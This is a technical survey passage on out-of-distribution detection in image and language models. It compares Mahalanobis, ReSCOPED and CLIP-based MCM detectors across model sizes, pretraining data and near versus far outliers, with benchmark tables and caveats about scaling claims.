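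*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) found that more accurate models detect outliers better only up to a point. It compared 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, using 21 detectors and eight sets of outliers. Up to 76.19% accuracy, which the standard recipe reaches, detection improved with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, it got slightly worse as accuracy rose (−0.08). Most of the less accurate models came from adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network.

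The feature-loss account would predict the decline at high accuracy if some training recipes raise accuracy by discarding features. Krumpl and colleagues found signs of this in models trained with MixUp, which blends two pictures and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another. These recipes compressed the embeddings and narrowed the range of the largest logits, so familiar images and outliers overlapped more. Performance dropped most for detectors based on the classifier's output and was more stable for those based on distances or embedding statistics.

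Krumpl and colleagues' results also suggest that part of the link between accuracy and outlier detection is arithmetic. On average, MSP scored 90.72% AUROC when they compared outliers only with familiar images that the model classified correctly, but 67.70% when they used only those it misclassified. MSP partly detects mistakes, and a more accurate classifier makes fewer of them. The overall AUROC is the average of the two figures, weighted by accuracy. It would be 0.7 × 90.72 + 0.3 × 67.70 = 83.8% at 70% accuracy and 86.1% at 80%, even if the model were no better at recognising outliers. The method based on Gram matrices scored 89.67% on the correctly classified images and 89.66% on the others, so higher accuracy would not raise its AUROC in this way.

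Krumpl and colleagues found that no detector was best for every recipe. The match between recipe and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. They kept the architecture and training data fixed, so their study doesn't test the effect of broader pretraining.

### Data, size and the geometry of embeddings

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, tested Mahalanobis detectors on a wide range of pretrained models. They used ImageNet-1k, the usual set of 1,000 classes, as the familiar data, along with five sets of outliers. The table gives the average FPR95 for some of their models, where lower is better. The ViT and DeiT3 models have the same basic architecture but different training recipes. The models pretrained on the larger ImageNet were then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k.

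| Model | Pretraining | Accuracy | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | ImageNet-1k only | 77.1% | 56.5% | 45.7% | 44.9% |
| ViT-Small | Larger ImageNet | 75.8% | 57.2% | 51.0% | 44.9% |
| ViT-Base | Larger ImageNet | 78.5% | 53.7% | 35.7% | 37.6% |
| ViT-Large | Larger ImageNet | 83.6% | 44.8% | 25.3% | 26.9% |
| DeiT3-Base | ImageNet-1k only | 83.5% | 55.0% | 43.3% | 40.8% |
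| DeiT3-Base | Larger ImageNet | 85.0% | 56.7% | 37.6% | 36.6% |
| DeiT3-Large | Larger ImageNet | 85.7% | 58.1% | 36.6% | 37.6% |

Broader pretraining helped at a fixed model size, and higher accuracy doesn't explain the gain. It raised ViT-Base's accuracy by only 1.4 points but cut its Mahalanobis FPR95 by 10 points. DeiT3-Base trained on ImageNet-1k alone was 5 points more accurate than the pretrained ViT-Base, but its FPR95 was nearly 8 points higher.

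Size also helped the ViTs a lot. With the same pretraining data, the Mahalanobis FPR95 fell from 51.0% for the small model to 25.3% for the large one. But DeiT3-Large was only one point better than DeiT3-Base with the Mahalanobis distance, and one point worse with the relative Mahalanobis distance, so the benefit of size seems to depend on how the model was trained.

To find out why the models differ, Janiak and colleagues repeated detection with only some of the directions in the embedding space. A ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k got its best results mainly from the low-variance directions, which the Mahalanobis distance weights most heavily.

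Models pretrained on large, diverse datasets also had variance spread across more directions, both overall and within each class. Fine-tuning then moved the classes further apart but left most of the variation within them intact. This is the most direct evidence that broad pretraining preserves features, and it helps explain why fine-tuning doesn't undo the benefit. These measurements don't show what the extra directions represent.

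The product of two properties of the familiar embeddings predicted detection well across models, and it was lower for models that detected outliers better. The first property is local intrinsic dimensionality, which uses the distances from a typical point to its 50 nearest neighbours to estimate how many independent directions the embeddings vary in around that point. The second is how steeply the variance within classes falls from the direction with the most variance to the direction with the least. The slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the variances measures this, and a steep line means that most of the variation lies in a few directions. A developer can compute the product without any outliers.

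Janiak and colleagues then changed the geometry by dividing each embedding by its length raised to a power β. Setting β = 0 leaves the embedding unchanged, and β = 1 gives it length one. Choosing β for each model from the familiar data alone lowered the average Mahalanobis FPR95 across 21 models from 40.4% to 37.2%. Using β = 1 for every model gave 37.6%. These gains are small compared with the differences between models, whose FPR95 ranged from 25.3% to 56.5% before adjustment.

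The results also show that detection depends on the distance used as well as the features. With the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21k but never fine-tuned had an FPR95 of 53.2%, worse than the 45.7% of a ViT-Base trained only on ImageNet-1k. The relative distance lowered the pretrained model's FPR95 to 39.8%, but it raised that of DINOv2, a model pretrained without labels, from 33.8% to 41.4%. This can happen because the relative distance cancels out features that don't separate the familiar classes, and those may be the features that reveal the outlier, as in the green car example.

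Broad pretraining does not improve every model's score with every detector. *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (Kuang and Wong, 2026) compared small models with and without pretraining on ImageNet-22k, the larger version of ImageNet. It used MSP, which relies on the classifier's confidence, and measured AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. The pretrained ViT scored 7.6 points higher than the one trained only on ImageNet-1k, but the pretrained DeiT3 scored 3.3 points lower. In Janiak and colleagues' results, broader pretraining also made MSP slightly worse for DeiT3-Base but clearly improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the embeddings. The classifier's confidence probably did not reflect features that the embeddings contained.

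Kuang and Wong also tested the models after compressing them by storing their numbers at 4-bit precision, which makes them smaller and faster. The pretrained ViT and DeiT3 lost 15.0 and 19.2 points of AUPR, compared with 9.5 and 12.0 for the versions trained only on ImageNet-1k. Compression can therefore remove some of the advantage of pretraining. The two DeiT3 models also differed in their data augmentation, so pretraining may not be the only cause of the difference in their losses.

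### Detection with frozen features and no labels

The work described so far mostly used models fine-tuned on the familiar classes, and Fort and colleagues considered fine-tuning important for near outliers. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil tested whether newer models still need it. They left the models unchanged and ran two very different detectors, given only unlabelled familiar examples, on 59 combinations of model and task, 51 with images and 8 with text.

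One detector is a global Mahalanobis distance. Without labels, it can't compute a centre for each class, so it measures how far an embedding lies from the centre of all the familiar ones. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts this same quantity. In the turtle example, the global distance would flag the green car because of its boxiness, but it can't flag an object in the gap between the classes. A yellowish-green object with a greenness of 0.5 and a boxiness of 0.1 would lie at the overall mean, so it would get the most familiar score possible. With labels, its squared distance from the nearest class centre would be 16.

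The other detector, ReSCOPED, looks at the local shape of the data instead. It works as follows:

1. Collect the frozen model's embeddings of the unlabelled familiar examples.
2. Train a small diffusion model, with about 8 million parameters, on these embeddings. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. From it, one can compute a vector s(z) that points in the direction in which familiar data becomes denser, and whose length shows how quickly the density rises.
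3. For a new input, compute T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z), where κ(z) measures how sharply the density curves around z.
4. Flag the input if its T value is unusual compared with those of the familiar examples.

T can reveal outliers that a test for low density would miss. Suppose the familiar embeddings follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions. Then s(z) = −z and κ(z) = 1,000, so T is the squared length of z divided by 1,000. Nearly every sample has a squared length close to 1,000, so T is close to 1, but T is 0 at the centre. Samples almost never fall near the centre, yet it has the highest density, so a detector that flagged only low-density points would accept it as familiar. Density models do sometimes assign outliers a higher probability than familiar data.

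ReSCOPED, which trains in about two minutes on one GPU, depends heavily on its embeddings. An earlier version, SCOPED, worked directly on images and scored 47.7% AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, slightly worse than chance. ReSCOPED scored 96.9% on the same task with embeddings from the large version of DINOv3, a family of vision transformers pretrained without labels.

For the harder direction, CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, Barkley and colleagues report 94.3% with ReSCOPED and frozen DINOv3-Large features. The fine-tuned hybrid model from 2021 still scores higher, at 96.23%. But frozen ViT-Base features scored only 67.19% with the Mahalanobis distance in 2021, so most of the gap between frozen and fine-tuned models has closed. The frozen approach also needs no labels, and one model can serve many tasks.

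### Results by model size

Barkley and colleagues tested DINOv3 in three sizes: Small (21 million parameters), Base (86 million) and Large (about 300 million). They used the small-image datasets and two harder tests with 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data. The outliers for the harder tests came from SSB-hard, which is based on Vaze and colleagues' hard set and has some flaws of its own, and NINCO, a smaller set checked to exclude familiar classes. The table shows AUROC.

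| Familiar data vs outliers | Detector | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 86.4% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| | ReSCOPED | 86.4% | 91.9% | 96.9% |
| ImageNet-200 vs SSB-hard | Mahalanobis | 71.4% | 79.5% | 86.5% |
| | ReSCOPED | 61.7% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet-200 vs NINCO | Mahalanobis | 70.0% | 80.0% | 90.8% |
| | ReSCOPED | 61.2% | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN (far) | Mahalanobis | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.3% |
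| | ReSCOPED | 99.4% | 96.8% | 96.9% |

The shortfall from the maximum AUROC of 100% is the share of wrongly ranked pairs. The next table shows how much of this shortfall each increase in model size removed with the Mahalanobis detector.

| Familiar data vs outliers | Small to Base | Base to Large |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 13.6 to 7.7 points (43% removed) | 7.7 to 3.0 points (61% removed) |
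| ImageNet-200 vs SSB-hard | 28.6 to 20.5 points (28% removed) | 20.5 to 13.5 points (34% removed) |
| ImageNet-200 vs NINCO | 30.0 to 20.0 points (33% removed) | 20.0 to 9.2 points (54% removed) |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN (far) | 0.3 to 1.0 points (increase) | 1.0 to 1.7 points (increase) |

On all three near out-of-distribution tests, going from Base to Large removed a larger share of the errors than going from Small to Base, even though the proportional increase in parameters was slightly smaller. There is no sign of diminishing returns in this range of model sizes.

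A larger model isn't always better at detecting outliers. On the far test, where the outliers were house numbers, AUROC fell from 99.7% to 98.3% as the model grew. That is still very good, but it means more than five times as many wrongly ranked pairs. ReSCOPED also did worse with the larger models. The reason isn't clear. On the CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 test, Barkley and colleagues noticed that the familiar embeddings spread out more as the model grew, while the outliers moved even further away. If the house numbers didn't move away as fast, the wider spread would make them harder to separate.

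Averaged over the two ImageNet-200 tests, the gap between the detectors shrank from 9.3 points for the small model to 3.7 for the base model and 0.5 for the large one. The Mahalanobis distance was ahead for the small model and ReSCOPED for the base model. Barkley and colleagues conclude that good embeddings make the choice of detector less important, because both simple and complex methods can find the relevant structure. This is plausible, but on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 the two detectors were within half a point of each other at every size, so for images the evidence comes mostly from the two ImageNet-200 tests. Barkley and colleagues also tested only two detectors, and acknowledge that others might behave differently.

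The number of combinations also makes the evidence look broader than it is. On seven of the nine small-image tasks, the Mahalanobis AUROC was at least 99.7% at every size of DINOv3, so these tasks provide almost no evidence about the effect of scale.

### Language models

Barkley and colleagues ran the same detectors on text, averaging the model's token vectors to get an embedding for each passage. They compared BERT with three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. In the CLINC150 test, the familiar data are requests that a virtual assistant can handle, and the outliers are requests outside its scope. In the SST test, the familiar data are film reviews, and the outliers are text from other sources. The CLINC150 outliers are nearer to the familiar data than the SST outliers are, because they are also short user requests. The table shows AUROC.

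| Model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1% | 81.5% | 96.5% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.6% | 85.6% | 93.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 86.7% | 86.1% | 93.4% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.3% | 90.0% | 95.1% | 94.9% |

Larger models were better at detecting the nearer outliers, though size helped less than it did with images. With the Mahalanobis distance, increasing Qwen3 from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters removed about a third of the shortfall on CLINC150. Every Qwen3 model beat the best fine-tuned version of BERT, which scored 82.1% on that test.

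On film reviews, model size made much less difference to the Mahalanobis detector. Frozen BERT beat all three Qwen3 models, and fine-tuned BERT did better still, at 98.1%. As with images, a larger model clearly helped on the harder test but not on the easy one. ReSCOPED improved a lot on film reviews as Qwen3 grew, but mainly because it did so badly with the smallest model. At 4 billion parameters, it just matched the Mahalanobis distance.

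These detectors are fast enough to run before a language model starts to answer. The model has to process the whole request anyway, and ReSCOPED can score the resulting vectors in about 5.4 milliseconds for the largest Qwen3 model tested. A developer could use the score to refuse a request or send it to another system. Scores based on only the first few words of a request were unstable but became more reliable as the model processed more of it.

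### Why three sizes don't make a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many models, that predicts performance from quantities such as model size and the amount of training data. The DINOv3 results all show the same trend on near outliers, but they are not enough to establish a scaling law.

The main problem is that Small, Base and Large all learned from the same larger model. The *DINOv3* (2025) paper describes training a model with 6.7 billion parameters and then producing the smaller ones by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one. The comparison therefore shows how much of the large model's knowledge networks of different sizes can absorb, but not what would happen if developers trained a model of each size from scratch.

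Distillation can make a large difference. *DINOv2* (2023), the paper on the previous generation, compared a ViT-Large distilled from a larger model with one of the same size trained from scratch, and the distilled model did better on all 12 benchmarks. Distillation therefore makes small models better than their size alone would suggest. However, a distilled model will probably not do much better than the model it learned from, so the improvement from Small to Large could level off as the models approach the performance of the 6.7-billion-parameter original.

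The results also don't follow a power law, the usual form of a scaling law. Under a power law, each fourfold increase in parameters would remove the same share of errors, but on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 that share rose from 43% to 61%. Three data points are too few to show what the pattern is.

The effect of model size is also distinct from the effects of data quantity and variety. The DINOv3 comparison doesn't test the effect of data, because all three models depend on the same large model and therefore on the same pretraining images. Janiak and colleagues' comparison of ViT-Base models shows a benefit from more data at a fixed model size. But the larger ImageNet has about ten times as many images and about twenty times as many classes, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more images from that of greater variety.

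The feature-loss account suggests that variety matters more than quantity, because a million extra pictures of turtles and sunflowers would still give a network little reason to learn about cars. The *DINOv3* paper offers some indirect support. Its developers started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and selected 1.689 billion that covered a more balanced range of visual concepts. They added images similar to those in existing datasets, along with some of the datasets themselves, including ImageNet. They then trained models for the same number of steps on the raw images and on this mixture. Accuracy at identifying plant and animal species was 70.1% with the raw images and 87.0% with the mixture, and accuracy on ImageNet was 84.8% and 87.2%. But the paper tested classification, not outlier detection, and some of the added images were similar to those in the tests.

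Comparisons between generations of DINO are also confounded, because several things changed at once. According to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025), a medical imaging paper that uses these models, the curated dataset grew from 142 million images for DINOv2 to 1.689 billion for DINOv3. The large model used for distillation grew from 1.1 to 6.7 billion parameters, and the developers added a new training objective.

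Barkley and colleagues tested the Base size of each DINO generation on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. With the Mahalanobis distance, AUROC was 89.5% for the original DINO, 95.2% for DINOv2 and 92.3% for DINOv3. DINOv3 did worse than DINOv2 on this near test despite having about twelve times as much curated data. Its average over the nine small-image tasks was higher (99.0% compared with 97.5%), but only because it was much better at telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers (99.0% compared with 82.9%). With ReSCOPED, DINOv3 also beat DINOv2 on the near test, by 91.9% to 89.4%.

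## How can an unfamiliar class be flagged from label names alone?

A model trained on image-text pairs, such as CLIP, can flag an unfamiliar class by comparing a picture with the names of the familiar classes. If no name fits the picture much better than the rest, the picture is probably an outlier. This works well when the outliers are very different from the familiar classes or the list of names is short. On the hardest near out-of-distribution tests, a threshold that keeps 95% of the familiar pictures still accepts between about half and nine tenths of the outliers.

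### From class names to a detection score

Zero-shot detection with CLIP works as follows:

1. Put each familiar class name into a sentence, such as "this is a photo of a dog".
2. Run the sentences through CLIP's text network and store the embeddings.
3. Run the picture through CLIP's image network to get its embedding.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the picture and each sentence.
5. Combine the similarities into one detection score, and flag the picture if the score is below a threshold.

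The first two steps happen only once per task, and the method needs no further training. The developer still needs some images from the familiar classes to set the threshold.

Fort and colleagues tried flagging unfamiliar classes from label names alone in 2021, using a CLIP model whose image network is a ViT-Base. Given only the names of the familiar classes, it scored 69.49% AUROC on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 and 89.17% with the datasets swapped. The 69.49% is worse than the 77.1% that Winkens and colleagues report for MSP on a network trained from scratch. Images of house numbers were much easier to flag, at 93.05% with the CIFAR-100 names and 96.90% with the CIFAR-10 names.

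Flagging CIFAR-10 images as unfamiliar from the CIFAR-100 label names is harder than the reverse, because "pickup truck" fits many CIFAR-10 automobiles fairly well, whereas none of the ten CIFAR-10 names fits a sunflower. Fort and colleagues got much better results by also giving CLIP the names of the outlier classes, but a developer often doesn't know those.

Fort and colleagues don't state the detection score for this baseline. They presumably used the highest class probability, because their usual score, the total probability of the familiar classes, would be 100% for every picture if the list had only those names.

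### Maximum Concept Matching

Ming and colleagues made the top probability into a general method, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM). Write sₖ(x) for the cosine similarity between picture x and the sentence for class k. With K familiar classes, the score is:

MCM(x) = maxₖ exp(sₖ(x)/τ) / [exp(s₁(x)/τ) + … + exp(s_K(x)/τ)]

This is the MSP formula with similarities in place of a trained classifier's logits. Lowering the temperature τ makes the softmax exaggerate differences between the similarities more. Ming and colleagues use τ = 1.

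Suppose the familiar classes are dog, cat and horse. The table gives made-up similarities for two pictures.

| Picture | Dog | Cat | Horse | Highest similarity | MCM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (a dog) | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.352 |
| Outlier | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.336 |

The dog and the outlier have the same highest similarity, so that value can't separate them. MCM can, because the dog matches one name much better than the others, while the outlier matches all three about equally. Their MCM scores are close together and close to 1/3, the lowest possible value with three classes, but a threshold of 0.34 would still separate them.

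De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, show what MCM measures at high temperatures:

MCM(x) ≈ 1/K + (highest similarity − average similarity) / (Kτ)

In the example, the highest similarity exceeds the average by 0.057 for the dog and by 0.007 for the outlier, and the approximation gives 0.352 and 0.336. On real data, replacing MCM with the highest similarity minus the average changed FPR95, the share of outliers accepted, by less than 0.2 points.

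The approximation also explains why the exact temperature τ matters little once it is high, since changing it then rescales the scores but barely changes their order. Ming and colleagues found similar performance for any temperature between 0.5 and 100.

At a low temperature, such as the value of about 0.01 that CLIP's own classifier uses, the score depends mostly on the gap between the best match and the runner-up. This gap is a poor guide when the list contains similar classes, because a familiar picture may match two of them almost equally well. On a list of 200 bird species, De la Jara and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 79.0% at CLIP's own temperature and 26.1% with MCM. Ming and colleagues tested a score based only on the gap between the top two similarities. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the familiar data, its AUROC was 70.22%, compared with 90.77% for MCM.

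### When does the softmax help?

Ming and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, MCM accepts no more outliers than the highest similarity does on its own. Their main assumption is that, for every outlier, the second-highest similarity exceeds the average of all the similarities below the highest by less than a small amount δ. This means that all the names except the best match fit the outlier about equally badly.

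The proof goes as follows:

1. MCM accepts a picture only if its highest similarity exceeds the average of the others by more than some margin m. If λ is the MCM threshold, m = τ(K − 1/λ)/(K − 1).
2. For an outlier, that lead is the gap between the highest and second-highest similarities, plus the gap between the second-highest and the average. By assumption, the latter is less than δ. An outlier that MCM accepts must therefore have a highest similarity above s₂ + m − δ, where s₂ is its second-highest similarity.
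3. If s₂ + m − δ is at least as high as the threshold for the highest similarity alone, that simpler score accepts the outlier too. MCM then accepts no outlier that the simpler score rejects.

Ming and colleagues express this condition as a minimum temperature, but raising the temperature does little to help meet it. A higher temperature moves all the scores towards 1/K, so the threshold λ also falls and m hardly changes. Whether the condition is met depends on how far the best match stands out from the rest in familiar pictures.

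They checked the condition with 100 ImageNet classes as the familiar data and photographs of plants as the outliers. They estimated the threshold for the highest similarity at 0.26, the second-highest similarity at 0.23, δ at 0.03 and λ at 0.011. These values give a margin m of 0.092, which meets the condition because it is more than 0.26 + 0.03 − 0.23 = 0.06. But if λ were 0.0105, which also rounds to 0.011, m would be 0.048 and the condition would fail. The second-highest similarity also varies from picture to picture, so a single estimate can't show that the condition holds for every outlier.

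The assumption is plausible for far outliers, such as a picture of a plant when the names are mostly of animals and objects. It should often fail for near outliers, because they can resemble several familiar classes at once. Suppose the list has many dog breeds but no wolf. A picture of a wolf might have a similarity of 0.255 to "husky", 0.25 to "malamute" and 0.15 to the average name, so δ would have to be at least 0.10. With the thresholds from the plant example, a detector that uses only the highest similarity would reject the wolf, because 0.255 is below 0.26. MCM would accept it, because the highest similarity exceeds the average by 0.105, more than the required 0.092.

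Even where the assumption holds, the theorem shows only that MCM does at least as well as the simpler score, and both can fail. A wolf might have similarities of 0.25, 0.18 and 0.17 to the labels dog, cat and horse. Its MCM score would be 0.350, almost the same as the dog's 0.352.

In experiments, the benefit of the softmax depends on the task. De la Jara and colleagues compared the two scores using CLIP with a ViT-Base image network. The table shows FPR95, averaged over several sets of near and far outliers.

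| Familiar classes | Highest similarity | MCM |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 75.7% | 60.7% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 44.8% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.5% | 19.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.6% | 82.8% |
| 200 bird species | 3.0% | 26.1% |

The softmax helps on ImageNet and hurts on the other three. De la Jara and colleagues explain this with two kinds of evidence, which they call level (how well the picture matches its best name in absolute terms) and sharpness (how far that match stands out from the others). MCM uses only sharpness, so similarities of 0.16, 0.08 and 0.07 give the same score as 0.26, 0.18 and 0.17, even though the first picture fits every name badly.

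This hurts MCM's performance in the bird task. A bird matches most of the 200 names fairly well, so its best match doesn't stand out much. A picture of a kitchen matches none of them, and the highest similarity reflects this, but MCM doesn't. The outliers came from general image collections, and De la Jara and colleagues didn't remove categories that overlap with the familiar ones, so the exact figures are less reliable than the size of the difference.

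### Results in 2022

Ming and colleagues built a near out-of-distribution test from ImageNet. ImageNet-10 has ten classes chosen to resemble those of CIFAR-10, including Siamese cat, Swiss mountain dog and garbage truck. ImageNet-20 has twenty related classes, such as timber wolf, zebra and steam locomotive. The table compares MCM with two detectors that use the same CLIP image network but learn from images of the familiar classes. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95.

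| Detector | ImageNet-10 vs ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-20 vs ImageNet-10 |
|---|---|---|
| MCM, names only | 98.71%, 5.00% | 98.09%, 12.91% |
| MSP, after fine-tuning | 98.31%, 9.38% | 97.70%, 12.51% |
| Mahalanobis distance on image embeddings | 85.60%, 78.32% | 89.94%, 43.03% |

MCM matched the fine-tuned detector without any training and far outperformed the Mahalanobis distance. But this is an easy test of near out-of-distribution detection, because the class lists are short and some ImageNet-20 classes, such as starfish and balloon, don't closely resemble anything in ImageNet-10.

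The Mahalanobis distance is also a weak baseline, because Ren and colleagues had already found that it works badly on frozen features. *ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) later compared more detectors on a much larger CLIP model, with ImageNet-1k as the familiar data and NINCO, a near set, as the outliers. MCM scored 88.78% AUROC, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance 85.22% and the relative version 89.25%, so the class names gave no advantage over the relative distance on this test.

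Ming and colleagues also tested MCM on the full list of ImageNet-1k classes. The outliers were plants, scenes from two collections, and textures, and most were far from the ImageNet classes. The table shows average AUROC for the Base and Large sizes of CLIP. The two trained detectors use a linear probe on CLIP's image features. Energy is the logarithm of the sum of exp(zₖ) over all logits zₖ, so unlike MSP it depends on their overall size.

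| Detector | Training | CLIP-Base | CLIP-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity, no softmax | None | 83.59% | Not tested |
| MCM | None | 90.77% | 91.49% |
| MSP | Last layer | 82.04% | 85.68% |
| Energy | Last layer | 92.26% | 93.50% |

Detection from names alone therefore beat one trained detector and lost to another that used the same features. Training the last layer raised CLIP-Large's accuracy on the familiar classes from 73.28% to 84.12%, yet MSP on the more accurate classifier detected outliers worse than MCM did without training. More accurate classifiers usually detect outliers better, and Ming and colleagues attribute this exception to the training objective. Ordinary classifier training pushes the correct logit well above the others, and adding a softmax makes the classifier overconfident about outliers too. CLIP's similarities are much more uniform (mostly between 0.1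 and 0.3), so a softmax brings out differences that would otherwise be hard to see.

The larger CLIP model raised MCM's average AUROC by only 0.72 points. AUROC rose by up to 2.2 points on the plants and both scene collections but fell from 86.11% to 84.88% on textures. A model with a convolutional image network and about as many parameters as CLIP-Base scored 89.97%, so architecture seems to matter less here than it did for the fine-tuned models of 2021.

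The number of class names mattered more. On the same four sets of outliers, CLIP-Base scored 99.78% with 10 ImageNet classes, 99.32% with 20, 94.48% with 100 and 90.77% with 1,000. Each added name gives an outlier another chance to match one closely.

Zero-shot detection can also avoid errors caused by fine-tuning. Ming and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset in which land birds usually appear against land and water birds against water. The outliers had the same kinds of background but no bird. MSP on a fine-tuned CLIP had an FPR95 of 39.57%, probably because fine-tuning taught the model to rely on the background, while MCM had 5.87%. The Mahalanobis distance on frozen image embeddings had a still lower FPR95 of 2.21%, so the benefit came from leaving the model unchanged, not from the class names.

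### Why does comparing pictures with names work?

Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, examined why detectors of this kind work. (A VLM is a vision-language model, such as CLIP.) Using ImageNet-1k as the familiar data, they found that on average a picture is more similar to the sentence for its own class than to any other, and that the highest similarity is usually greater for familiar pictures than for outliers, although the two ranges overlap.

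Both findings follow from CLIP's training objective, but the size of the first effect is doubtful. Lee, Cao and colleagues report an average similarity of about 0.51 for the correct class and 0.22 for the highest-scoring wrong one. The 0.51 is well above the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Ming and colleagues observed for CLIP, and such a large gap between the correct and wrong classes is hard to reconcile with a classifier that gets about a third of ImageNet pictures wrong.

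Lee, Cao and colleagues argue that text lets a detector base its score on what a picture shows, whereas image-only detectors mostly respond to unusual visual statistics. In their tests, CLIP with a ViT-Base image network averaged 92.62% AUROC, while the best image-only detector reached 87.81%. That comparison can't isolate the effect of text, because the image-only models were trained only on ImageNet-1k, while CLIP was trained on far more varied data. Their CLIP detector also used extra sentences describing unrelated objects, which MCM doesn't use. Ming and colleagues' comparisons on a single image network are better controlled, and they show that the advantage of text depends on which image-only score it is compared with.

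### How much does the wording matter?

A developer can change the score by rewording the sentences that contain the class names. Ming and colleagues tried five templates, including "a blurry photo of a…" and "a photo of many…", and averaged the text embeddings for each class. With CLIP-Large on ImageNet-1k, this cut the average FPR95 from 38.17% to 35.23%. Averaging 80 templates was slightly worse than averaging five. The averaging adds no computation to scoring a picture, because the developer can do it in advance.

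Lee, Cao and colleagues measured the effect of wording more systematically by rewriting the sentences for the familiar classes with synonyms, paraphrases and different sentence structures. They compared the change in AUROC with how far the text embeddings had moved from the originals and found a correlation of about −0.42, so detection tended to get worse as the embeddings moved further away. But this distance explains only about 18% of the variation, so it can't reliably predict whether a particular rewording will make detection worse.

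Changes to the pictures mattered less. AUROC stayed fairly stable when Lee, Cao and colleagues added blur or most kinds of noise, though heavy salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels) lowered it more. They used a detector with extra sentences and the same mostly far outliers as Ming and colleagues' ImageNet-1k test. Wording may matter more for near outliers, whose scores are closer to those of familiar pictures, but neither study tested this.

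### Newer models on near outliers

Most of the 2022 results were for far outliers, and results for near outliers are much worse. De la Jara and colleagues ran MCM on CLIP and two image-text models from 2025, Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder (PE-Core). All three use ViT-Base image encoders with 16 by 16 pixel patches. The near sets for ImageNet are SSB-hard and NINCO, which has 5,879 images from 64 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). The table shows FPR95, which would be 95% for a detector whose output didn't depend on the image.

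| Familiar data vs outliers | CLIP | SigLIP 2 | PE-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k vs SSB-hard | 88.7% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| ImageNet-1k vs NINCO | 79.9% | 65.8% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet-1k vs plants (far) | 31.9% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| ImageNet-200 vs SSB-hard | 61.1% | 37.1% | 48.2% |
| ImageNet-200 vs NINCO | 53.3% | 29.8% | 38.5% |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 87.3% | 52.2% |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 35.6% | 31.8% | 18.2% |

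On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, CLIP did little better than a detector that ignores the picture. SigLIP 2 and PE-Core improved on CLIP in every row, though sometimes only slightly. SigLIP 2 did best on the near ImageNet tests and PE-Core on the CIFAR tests. Since the image networks are about the same size, these gains probably come from different training data and methods.

A bigger model also seems to help. Adaloglou and colleagues tested MCM on ImageNet-1k vs NINCO using CLIP with a ViT-Huge image network, two sizes above Base. The FPR95 was 49.00%, so MCM still accepted about half of the near outliers. The Base model had an FPR95 of 79.9% in De la Jara and colleagues' tests, but the larger model also had different training data. On the larger model, using the highest similarity without a softmax accepted 58.03% of the near outliers.

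Some extensions use more than the familiar names but still need no information about outliers. One trains a last layer on unlabelled familiar pictures, using CLIP's predictions as the labels. Adaloglou and colleagues found that this reduced FPR95 on NINCO from 49.00% to 42.57%. Another, GL-MCM, adds a score for how well individual parts of the picture match the names. De la Jara and colleagues found that, averaged over the near outliers of 13 tasks, GL-MCM lowered FPR95 for CLIP from 58.4% to 54.9%, but raised it from 52.9% to 54.5% for SigLIP 2 and from 46.5% to 48.7% for PE-Core.

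De la Jara and colleagues propose the Complementary Evidence Guard, which takes a measure of level, a measure of sharpness and the detector's original score, and converts each into a percentile among 1,000 unlabelled familiar pictures. The final score is the lowest of the three. A picture at the 3rd percentile on level, the 70th on sharpness and the 60th on the original score gets a 3, and the detector flags it. Applied to MCM on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, the guard reduced SigLIP 2's FPR95 from 87.3% to 63.7% but raised PE-Core's from 52.2% to 56.8%. On ImageNet-1k vs NINCO, it reduced CLIP's FPR95 from 79.9% to 72.0% but raised SigLIP 2's from 65.8% to 70.3%.

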